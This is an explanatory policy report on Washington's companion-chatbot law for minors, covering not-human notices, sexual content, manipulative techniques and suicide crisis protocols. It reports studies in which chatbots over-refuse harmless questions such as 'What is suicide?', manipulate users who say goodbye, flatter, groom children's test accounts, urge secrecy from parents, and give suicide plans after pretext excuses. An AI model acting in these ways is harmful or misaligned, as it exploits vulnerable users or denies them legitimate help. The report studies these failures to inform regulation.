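People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is not human. In interviews reported in *Digital Companionship* (2025), most users of the companion app Replika described emotional connections as strong as those with people, or stronger, while remaining aware that the chatbot was artificial. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or spread gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminding users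 that a chatbot is not human could strengthen their attachment instead of weakening it.

The two researchers also argue that a reminder may hurt people who are already isolated. Laestadius said that telling such a person that their one source of support is not human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". They fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thinking in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. They cite a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed that wish. The message shows that the wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused or strengthened it.

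The evidence for the milder form of distress is better. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told a chatbot that it was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". But this person already knew they were talking to an AI. A notice might make the sadness worse by bringing it up at a bad moment, or it might have no effect. The two arguments also conflict slightly, since a reminder that users barely notice is unlikely to upset many of them.

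Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research into when to send reminders and when to pause them, but they do not want to abolish them. MSUToday (2026), Michigan State University's news site, reports that they also want to find the best wording. Washington's law leaves operators room to experiment with wording but little room to experiment with timing. If a notice falls due while a 14-year-old is describing how lonely she is, the operator cannot delay it until she feels better. The operator could give the notice early, at a calmer point in the chat, or pair it with a suggestion to talk to someone she trusts.

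### The proposal to ban "I"

After testifying about first-person language, Pincus emailed the House committee to ask it to add "using first-person language", such as "I" or "me", to the list of manipulative techniques. He argued that this language "constantly implies that the chatbot is a person". The list is not exhaustive, so a court could in theory include the technique anyway, but he expected companies' lawyers to argue that the legislature had not meant to include it.

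A chatbot may say "I" hundreds of times between one notice that it is artificial and the next. The children in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt less close to the chatbot that avoided speaking about itself in the first person. However, that chatbot also made no promises of support and was less warm in general, so the experiment cannot show how much the pronoun mattered.

Lawmakers had good reasons to leave out the proposed ban on chatbots saying "I". It would prohibit "I am an AI", the clearest answer to a child who asks whether the chatbot is human. It would also make ordinary help sound stilted and rule out most fictional characters, while a developer could avoid it by having the chatbot call itself "your friend Luna". A ban would be more exposed to a free-speech challenge than a factual notice. The more worrying sentences in the experiment were claims to care about the child and promises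 to always be there, and a rule could restrict those without banning "I".

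## Which sexual and manipulative behavior does it restrict?

An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit content or "suggestive dialogue" with minors. It must also take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, which start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The law gives eight examples, such as excessive praise and encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents. Researchers have found most of these techniques in companion apps. The best evidence that they work comes from experiments on adults, whom this part of the law does not protect.

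### Sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue

Lawmakers kept the sexual-content duty as the sponsors filed it and did not define its two terms, "sexually explicit content" and "suggestive dialogue." The first is clearer, since a graphic description or image of sex plainly qualifies. The second must cover something milder, or it would add nothing. People usually call a remark suggestive when it hints at sex without describing it, so the term probably covers innuendo, sexual flirting and role-play that builds toward a sex scene but skips the scene itself.

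A filter that looks for explicit words would miss much of this behavior. In *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a test of Character.ai, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action reports that filters blocked some explicit messages to accounts registered to children but let through the flirting that came before them.

The restriction on suggestive dialogue is harder to apply to fiction. Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks for help with a short story in which two classmates share a first kiss at a school dance. A kiss need not be suggestive, and the law restricts suggestive dialogue "with minors", which arguably covers talking to her suggestively but not helping her write about other people. The operator's position is weaker if she plays one classmate and the chatbot plays the other. The chatbot is then engaging in a romantic exchange with her, and the law's separate limit on romance could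 apply even if the scene isn't suggestive.

The law has no exception for sex education either. A 16-year-old who asks how to use a condom needs an answer that names body parts. That answer isn't suggestive, since it neither hints nor flirts, and a court would probably not treat plain medical information as sexually explicit content. But an operator that fears a lawsuit may have its chatbot refuse anyway. The same caution could stop a chatbot from explaining the Nurse's bawdy jokes in *Romeo and Juliet* to a ninth grader.

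Operators have one textual argument for a narrow reading. The law's statement of intent mentions "restrictions on sexually explicit content" but not suggestive dialogue, so lawmakers may have meant only dialogue that is nearly explicit. The argument is not very strong, since the duty itself names both.

Some teenagers want limits but worry about how broad they will be. In accounts collected in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user described a chatbot that continued using sexual language after learning that the user was underage. Another objected to restrictions that treat sex as the main use of these apps, when many teenagers use them for "comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of romantic role-play on Character.ai, warns that users may move to less regulated platforms if companies restrict chatbots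 too heavily. It cites demand for such role-play and Reddit complaints about too little sexual content. This evidence shows frustration but not how many users would leave.

### The eight manipulative techniques

| Technique | Invented output that the law probably covers | Invented output that it probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "I've been thinking about you all day. Come and talk?" | "Your Spanish quiz is tomorrow. Want to practice?" |
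| Excessive praise | "You're the most special person I've ever talked to." | "Your second paragraph is much clearer than your first." |
| Romantic bonds | "I love being your boyfriend." | "It sounds as if you like him. What do you two talk about?" |
| Simulated distress when the user wants to leave | "You're going? I'll be so lonely here." | "Good night! Good luck in the race." |
| Isolation or exclusive reliance | "Your friends will never understand you like I do." | "I'm sorry they left you out. Who else could you sit with?" |
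| Secrecy from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's not tell your mom about us." | "Hide the cake so your dad doesn't see it before his party." |
| Discouraging breaks | "Don't stop now. You can sleep later." | "We can pick up the story here next time." |
| Spending to keep the relationship | "Buy me the rose so I know you still care." | "You've used today's free messages. More cost $5 a month." |

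The first technique covers only prompts to return for support or company, so it does not include study reminders. The hardest cases to judge will be notifications from role-play characters, such as "The dragon is waking up", which invite a user back to a story and to a character she may be fond of. Operators usually have considerable control over notifications, so a company that schedules lonely-sounding ones would struggle to argue that its safeguards failed to catch them.

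The law restricts praise only when it is excessive and "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The second condition is hard to apply to software that writes its own replies. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, note that chatbots may flatter people because companies train them on the answers that consumers prefer. A chatbot could therefore tell a girl that her ordinary poem is a masterpiece without anyone at the company deciding that it should. A family could argue that training a chatbot to please its users is a design choice, while the company could answer that it meant to make the chatbot helpful.

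The limit on romance applies regardless of purpose, with no exception for fiction or for a user who asks for romance. It covers a chatbot that plays a teenager's boyfriend, even if the conversation never becomes sexual. It is less clear whether the limit covers a chatbot that reads Romeo's lines while a student rehearses Juliet's. The law describes all the manipulative techniques it restricts as ones that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", and reading a part in a school play probably doesn't do that.

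The fourth technique is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment in response to a sign that the user wants to end the conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. A chatbot that says it is lonely in the middle of a chat falls outside this example, though a court could still treat the statement as manipulative.

The law's isolation example covers outputs "designed to promote" withdrawal from family or friends, exclusive reliance on the chatbot, or similar "inappropriate emotional dependence". A chatbot that advised a girl to avoid a friend who bullies her would not be isolating her if it also encouraged her to spend time with other people. The word "inappropriate" implies that some dependence is acceptable, but the law does not specify how much.

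Read literally, the secrecy example covers a chatbot that encourages a child to hide a birthday cake from a parent. A court would probably exclude this because planning a surprise party does not build a relationship with the chatbot. The harder cases are a gay teenager who is not ready to come out to his parents and a child who would be in danger if she told a violent father something. A chatbot can tell the teenager that the timing is up to him without urging him to hide anything. The phrase "parents or other trusted adults" helps in the second case because it seems to assume that the child can trust the parent.

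The example about breaks covers "statements" designed to discourage them or to suggest that the minor needs to return often. An interactive story that stops at a cliffhanger may keep a teenager up late without telling her to stay, so it probably falls outside this example. A daily login bonus might also fall outside it, unless the app urges her not to miss the bonus.

The restriction on requests for money "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" does not cover an ordinary price notice. It is less clear whether it covers "Upgrade so I can remember you better". The operator could argue that this accurately describes a paid memory feature, while a parent could object that it asks a child to pay to be remembered.

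### An open list

The bill as filed named only prompts to return, excessive praise and simulated distress. Lawmakers kept those three word for word and added the other five, which cover a chatbot that plays a child's boyfriend, tells her to hide the relationship from her parents or asks her for gifts.

The list is not exhaustive, because both versions introduce it with "including", but the law does not define "manipulative". A parent who relied on an unlisted technique would have to persuade a court both that it was manipulative and that it built or prolonged an emotional relationship. Warmth can build a relationship without manipulating anyone. For example, a chatbot that asks how a boy's grandmother is recovering probably makes him feel closer to it.

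The final law also requires an operator to take reasonable measures to "prevent" sexual content but to "prohibit" manipulative techniques. An operator might argue that it only has to forbid manipulation in the chatbot's instructions, even if the chatbot sometimes doesn't follow them. The limit on claims to be human gives this argument some support, because it requires measures to "prohibit and prevent" those claims. But if the operator knew that its chatbot regularly violated the instruction, a court could well find that relying on it was unreasonable.

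### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, which is when the fourth technique applies. They tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

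Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none, which suggests that an operator can build a companion that doesn't manipulate users into staying.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, which do not match Washington's list neatly:

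- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34% of manipulative replies)
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if abandoned (21%)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user will miss (16%)
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- ignoring the goodbye (3%).

Only the second clearly simulates the feelings the law names. "You're leaving already?" might also count if it sounds hurt. The law would cover the others only if they fell under its example about discouraging breaks or its general ban on manipulative techniques.

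The same researchers then tested whether the tactics keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
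|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies worked, but the extra time was short, and the study's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement looks large partly because people who got a polite farewell did almost nothing afterward. It is more troubling that curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, while enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people were simply being polite to the software.

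Washington's law does not name the "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective but expresses no distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment. A court could still treat it as a statement designed to discourage breaks, but a family would have an easier case if the law had named it. In another experiment, participants who saw the reply were no more likely than those who saw a neutral one to say that they would stop using the app or that the company deserved to be sued. Customer complaints would therefore give companies little reason to drop it.

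It also worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. None of the experiments included minors or followed people for weeks. Keeping someone in a chat for another minute is different from making them dependent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

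De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chatbots. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and so among the most absorbed users.

### Notifications, levels and purchases

Other techniques on the list involve an app's design as much as its conversation. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi for their paper *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). They created accounts, explored the free features, bought subscriptions and recorded what each app did after they had been away for 4 and 25 hours. They did not pose as minors. They counted 276 instances of design that favored the company at the user's expense.

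All five apps nudged users to come back regularly, for example with notifications or expressions of worry about their absence. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. They also assigned levels to a user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Replika placed the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens and had it react warmly when the user bought it something.

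Washington's list covers a worried message from a character, which is a prompt to return for companionship. Daily coins are harder to fit in because they are a reward, not an emotional appeal. The levels might count as soliciting purchases if a user has to pay to advance and the app presents paying as the way to keep or deepen the relationship.

Rauh and colleagues also told each app that they would unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's chatbot answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The law explicitly covers a chatbot's expressions of distress when a user wants to delete an account, so this reply would be a clear example if a known minor received it. But it was a single message, and the researchers did not measure how often the app sends such replies.

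### Tests with children's accounts

In 2025, adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action created accounts on the companion app Character.ai for five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and told every chatbot the child's age. They talked to 50 chatbots for 15 minutes each, then held longer conversations with the 26 that contributed their own ideas and questions. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies. These included 296 instances of sexual exploitation or grooming, all from chatbots with adult personas, and 173 of emotional manipulation.

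The chatbots in these conversations combined several of the techniques on Washington's list. They praised the children excessively, claimed to feel abandoned when the children were away, and told them to hide romantic relationships from their parents. One superhero character gave a 14-year-old tips for sneaking his phone into school so they could keep talking. When the researchers stopped replying, many chatbots sent messages asking them to come back.

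The test shows that the app's safeguards could fail repeatedly even when both the account and the conversation gave the child's age. The total of 669 does not show what an average child would encounter, because the researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, concentrated on the most responsive chatbots and did not report how many harmless replies they received. The test took place before Character.ai banned open-ended chat for minors, which the researcher Michael Robb dates to November 2025.

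Common Sense Media reached similar conclusions when it tested several companion apps, including Character.ai, Nomi and Replika, with experts from Stanford's medical school. It published the results in April 2025 (*AI Companions Decoded*, 2025). Its testers easily obtained sexual role-play even with Character.ai's safeguards for teenagers switched on (*Social AI Companions*). When testers mentioned that friends were worried about their use of the app, the companions discouraged them from listening, which resembles the isolation that Washington's law describes.

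Companies dispute how much such tests reveal. Wall Street Journal reporters posed as 13- to 17-year-olds in hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots, some of which turned sexually explicit. Meta called the testing "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. That is one response in 5,000, which is reassuring about a typical message but less so about a teenager who sends hundreds a week. The average also does not show whether a few users received most of the sexual content.

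PPC Land reports that sexual or romantic role-play was the largest category of children's companion chats, at 36.4%, in data from Aura, which sells family-safety products. It peaked among 13-year-olds, according to Futurism's *Kid Vicious*. Aura's category includes flirty and affectionate messages as well as explicit ones, and its figures do not distinguish role-play started by the child from role-play started by the chatbot.

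Some companies had barely started on the measures that Washington will require. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion services about their practices between July and September 2025. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Nomi and Chub AI did not check both users' messages and the chatbots' replies for harmful material across all their models, and Chai did not check all replies. Nomi and Chub AI employed nobody dedicated to safety or moderation. Such an operator could not plausibly claim to have taken reasonable measures against sexual content. Nomi has since reported improving its detection of child sexual abuse and self-harm material, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

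*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a review of six romantic AI platforms' policies, found that Grok accepted users as young as 13 and warned them about "sexual situations" but offered no restricted mode for minors. If such a service knows that a user is 14, a warning alone would not satisfy HB 2225, which requires the service to try to prevent such content.

### Are the terms too vague?

In its February 2026 testimony, the Reason Foundation said the terms "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" were too subjective to enforce consistently. It predicted that lawsuits would depend on tone, context and intent, and that cautious companies would also block harmless conversations. It wanted lawmakers to focus on features that anyone can test, such as the notice that a chatbot is not human.

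The criticism is fair when applied to praise. Sensible people could disagree about whether "You're such a talented writer" is excessive, and they couldn't tell from the words alone why the chatbot produced them. The criticism is weaker for instructions to keep secrets from parents or requests for gifts, which a tester can recognize in a transcript. The Reason Foundation also proposed a legal defense for companies that gave the required notices and followed a crisis protocol. But the defense excluded the duties on sexual content and manipulation, so the amendment would have left operators no more certain about the terms the foundation criticized.

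The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission on technology, also recommends legislation that focuses on design features rather than content. Washington could, for example, have banned emotional notifications to minors or relationship levels that cost money. Such rules would be easier to check, and perhaps easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, but they would do little about a chatbot that tells a lonely boy his friends do not care about him. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes chatbot bills as attempts "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship", and a rule with that aim can hardly avoid the content of conversations.

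Recent research suggests that even the vaguer duties can be tested. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 clinicians to write scenarios and 22 safety criteria, including whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence and whether it crosses romantic or sexual boundaries. They ran 32,555 conversations between 18 AI models and a simulated teenager, and used another AI model to grade the results. They counted a model as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario.

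The scenarios ran both with and without an instruction telling the model that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. The instruction cut the failure rate for emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, and for romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. When the simulated teenager turned down a suggestion to seek support from other people, the failure rate for emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction, but by only 1.6 points with it.

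An operator could add a similar instruction in an afternoon, so one that had not tried this would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures. The remaining failures suggest that the instruction may not be enough by itself. The test is also a limited guide to the law because its conversations had at most 20 exchanges, so they could not show how a relationship develops over months, and it did not cover notifications or purchases.

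The grades also leave much room for argument. With the instruction, 67% of the results for emotional dependence were "partly met", up from 42% without it. A court faced with such a result would still have to decide whether the operator broke the law. The AI grader's agreement with the clinicians on the chatbots' replies was moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that figure is based on only 58 judgments.

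Some large companies can already run such tests. Hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai handled sex, drugs and suicide, according to *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026). A startup too small to hire hundreds of testers could instead run simulated conversations like those of Mock and colleagues.

The main argument for keeping the list open is that companies could design their products around a closed one. Pincus gave an example when he criticized the filed bill's reference to unprompted questions. He suggested that a developer could have its chatbot say it wanted to ask a question but was not sure the user wanted to hear it. The user would probably tell it to go ahead, and the question would no longer be unprompted.

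His invented line works much like the "one more thing" reply that kept people talking longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. If the law had covered only its eight examples, it could have missed that reply, even though the study describing it had appeared months before the sponsors filed the bill. Lawmakers could have kept the list open and still reduced the uncertainty by defining "suggestive dialogue" and "manipulative", and by stating that sex education and ordinary encouragement are allowed.

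## What must happen when a user mentions suicide or self-harm?

HB 2225 requires every operator to have a crisis protocol for identifying signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and referring the user to help. The law's crisis duties apply whether or not the operator knows a user's age, so they also protect a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date. In recent tests, leading chatbots almost always gave a referral when a user mentioned suicide directly. But they often missed indirect signs, and many stopped suggesting outside help as soon as the user refused it.

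### What the crisis protocol must do

The final text of HB 2225 bars an operator from making a companion chatbot available "unless it maintains and implements" a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) and expressions of self-harm. An operator that wrote a policy but never built it into the product would not meet this requirement.

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that she wishes she could go to sleep and not wake up. The operator's protocol must include "reasonable methods" for recognizing this as possible suicidal thinking. The response must then refer her to appropriate crisis resources, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to commit it. The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent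 to cause death", so this last duty also covers suicide methods.

Detection methods only have to be reasonable, so a single missed message does not prove a violation. The referral duty is stricter because it has no such qualifier. If the operator's system flags a user's message and the chatbot then changes the subject, the operator has a much weaker argument that it complied.

The response may be "automated or human-mediated", but few operators could rely on people to send it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Most referrals will have to be automatic to arrive while the user is still in the chat.

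Lawmakers wrote in their statement of intent that they wanted safeguards for users in "emotional crisis", but the duties cover only suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so a minor who describes a panic attack is not entitled to a referral. The version the House passed in February would have required a protocol for "expressions of harm", which might have included threats to hurt other people. The Senate changed the phrase to "self-harm". According to Tobey and colleagues, several other states' protocols cover further dangers, such as violence toward others.

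### Eating disorders

Operators must also have reasonable methods for identifying eating disorders, which the law treats as a form of suicidal ideation or self-harm. This matters because a chatbot that coaches a girl through a starvation diet can injure her even if suicide never comes up. However, the provision is a poor match for the rest of the protocol.

An operator could argue that its duty to prevent harmful content does not cover tips for hiding skipped meals. The law mentions eating disorders only in the duty to identify them, and its definition of self-harm requires intentional injury, whereas a girl with an eating disorder may believe she is getting healthier. A family could answer that the law already classes eating disorders as self-harm. The family's reading seems better, since it would be strange to require an operator to spot an eating disorder and then allow its chatbot to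 make the disorder worse.

Gluck asks how operators will distinguish harmful language from benign or health-related content. A high school wrestler who asks how to lose four pounds before a weigh-in may be following his coach's plan, or he may be ill. His question alone does not show which is true, but a history of similar questions might, so chatbots with memory have an advantage over those that assess each message separately.

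Even when detection works, a suicide hotline is a poor fit for a question about calories. An eating-disorder helpline would often be more "appropriate", but the law, as worded, seems to require a suicide hotline or crisis text line as well. An operator could list both and explain what each is for.

### Chatbots may still discuss suicide

HB 2225 restricts companion chatbot content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. A chatbot may still ask a user whether he is thinking about suicide, and it may comfort a girl whose brother died that way. Fisher Phillips' summary of the law wrongly states that it prohibits companion chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The law uses the words "cannot discuss" only in its exemption for video game bots. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the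 restriction correctly.

The original bill would have required operators to prevent content "encouraging or describing self-harm", which might have included a summary of a novel whose main character cuts herself. The House narrowed this to descriptions of how to commit self-harm.

An operator that relied on the mistaken summary could make its chatbot less helpful to a suicidal teenager. Fisher Phillips advises companies to use filters to keep bots from holding "triggering conversations" about suicide. A filtered chatbot might give the teenager a phone number and refuse to say anything else.

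Some chatbots are already too cautious. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research for Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that offers counseling by text message. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes one study in which many chatbots refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" In another, only 4% of responses to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention content.

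The opposite failure is a chatbot that accepts excuses too easily. Zuromski and colleagues also describe a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, whose researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a step-by-step suicide plan. When it refused, it often answered after the researchers said the information was "for a presentation" or "for a friend".

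Washington's restriction has no exception for school projects or research, so a chatbot may not give instructions for suicide or self-harm even if a user says they are for one of those purposes. The restriction should rarely interfere with real homework. For example, a chatbot can help a student prepare a talk on suicide prevention by explaining the warning signs and how to support a friend, without describing any method.

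### What the law leaves out

Washington does not require operators to follow a clinical standard. California and Oregon do require evidence-based methods, according to Mayer Brown. Gluck expects Washington's looser standard to allow more variation between operators. One company might work with psychologists to train a detection system, while another might search messages for a list of words and argue that this is reasonable for a small business.

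The Reason Foundation cited the protocol requirement as an example of the clear, testable rules it prefers. It is easy to test whether a protocol exists, but much harder to decide whether its detection methods are reasonable. Requiring evidence-based methods would only partly help, because Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on how well the chatbots people actually use detect suicide risk in real time.

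Washington's law also doesn't require a further step if a user remains in danger after the first referral. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. A Washington operator could arguably comply by having its chatbot give a hotline number once and then return to the role-play. A family's best reply would be that the law requires a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation as well as detecting it, and that one message does not address a continuing danger.

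Operators also have no duty to notify parents, even when they know the user is a child. Many parents would want to know, and they can do things a hotline cannot, such as staying with the child overnight. But Zuromski and colleagues list fear of parental notification among the reasons suicidal young people do not seek help. They add that a parent may be part of the danger and that research has not shown how a chatbot could recognize this. An operator also could not notify parents if it did not know the user's age or who the parents were.

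Washington requires only that the resources be "appropriate", so operators don't have to offer one designed for young people. They could still choose a text line for teenagers, which may suit a 13-year-old who shares a bedroom and doesn't want her sister to overhear a call. Oregon lets a chatbot refer users under 25 to a youth line instead of the national 988 suicide and crisis lifeline.

### How do chatbots respond to young people in crisis?

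Companion chatbots performed badly in a 2025 study of how chatbots respond to teenagers' health concerns. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher played a teenager with each chatbot in three scenarios: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two pediatricians then judged the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

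| Result | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that the teenager needed further help | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |
| Gave a clinically appropriate response | 22.2% | 83.3% |

Only a third of the conversations were about suicidal thoughts, but the ratings were similar across scenarios. A companion app that still gave so few referrals would violate Washington's law once it takes effect. The study also found that fewer than half of the companion chatbots had a published policy on self-harm content, while all of the general assistants had one.

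Teenagers may refer to suicide in ways that a word list would miss. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether 10 therapy and companion bots would support bad ideas from fictional teenagers. In one scenario, a girl said that she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the bots supported the idea, according to Zuromski and colleagues. The law requires operators to identify "expressions" of suicidal ideation, which include euphemisms. If an operator's methods miss a euphemism, whether those methods were reasonable may depend on how well known the euphemism is.

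Zuromski and colleagues report that general-purpose chatbots have improved significantly at responding to direct statements such as "I want to end it", but still struggle when a teenager's warning signs appear across several messages. In Common Sense Media's tests, companion apps had trouble even with direct statements.

Mock and colleagues found the same weakness in their November 2026 tests of 18 recent models. When a simulated teenager showed risk factors for suicide without mentioning suicide, the models failed to respond properly in 52% of cases. Telling the models that the user was a teenager and that safety came first did not change this rate, although it cut the failure rate across all 22 criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. An operator that relied on such an instruction to detect suicide risk would be using a method that did not work in the best available test.

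The models did even worse after a teenager mentioned recent self-harm, failing about 75% of the time with or without the instruction. But a chatbot could fail the clinicians' test and still comply with Washington's law. To pass, it had to check for suicidal intent and injury, whereas the law requires only a referral and a safeguard against harmful content.

With the instruction, failure rates for suicide, self-harm, abuse and other immediate dangers varied widely by model, from 10.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 48.5% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The test used different reasoning settings for different models, so it did not compare the models alone. But a startup building a companion app chooses both the model and the settings, and a court could consider that choice when deciding whether the startup's methods were reasonable.

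Mock and colleagues also examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. At the start of a conversation, the reasoning rarely left out a detail that clinicians had flagged, but in 30% of cases it included the detail without identifying it as a danger.

Simulations cannot show how often chatbots harm real teenagers. A 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure is worrying, but it is self-reported, and some teenagers may have counted a chatbot's failure to object as encouragement.

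### What happens after a user refuses help?

A teenager who confides in a chatbot because she does not want to talk to anyone else may well refuse a referral. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

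Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the chatbot's first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. On this evidence, the models already do most of what Washington requires when a user mentions suicide directly.

The 17 chatbots behaved very differently after the first refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals out of 10. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, so it almost always stopped after the first. Eight chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version stopped sooner.

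How often a chatbot repeats a referral does not show how much concern it expresses for the user. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued to recommend help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the conversation had moved to medieval history. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

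The case for asking why the user refused help is stronger. In basic suicide prevention training, volunteers practice finding out what keeps a person from getting help, such as cost or fear of the hospital, and then working on that problem. Chatbots asked about such barriers in only 2% of the 8,818 replies in which they urged the user to seek help.

The chatbots that gave up soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When the simulated user refused help and said it would rather keep talking, Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", and also asked about the user's safety. A chatbot that regularly offered itself to a known minor in place of other help could conflict with the law's separate limit on exclusive reliance.

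Mock and colleagues collected the models' reasoning, which helps explain why chatbots stop. In 6% of cases, a model identified a risk but chose to skip or delay a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. One model's reasoning was that the user did not want to tell anyone, so it "won't push resources". The models seem to respect refusals, which is normally good manners, even when a person is in danger.

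Nepal and colleagues' simulated user had no age or life history, and always refused in the same scripted words. They also tested the underlying models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their apps. Those instructions could make a chatbot more careful, or less careful if they tell it to stay in character as a devoted boyfriend. The results therefore do not show that companion apps have overcome the failures Brewster and colleagues found.

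### Do referrals lead to help?

Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the crisis resources that chatbots recommend. They cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. The interviews cannot establish how often chatbot users in general follow these referrals, because people who called a crisis line and got help may have had less reason to keep using a chatbot.

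Research outside chatbots also suggests that many people do not follow a referral. Nepal and colleagues cite a finding that most people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide do not call it. But a referral takes almost no effort to send, so it can be worthwhile even if few people act on it.

A review by Zuromski and colleagues found that text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term and that young users find them helpful, but there is not enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior. The reviewers work for such a service, which makes their caution about its benefits more credible.

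One proposal is a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counselor instead of only displaying a phone number. A teenager would not have to leave the chat, find the number or explain everything again. Researchers have not yet tested whether this helps more young people than an ordinary referral does. A counselor also might be busy when the user agrees to talk.

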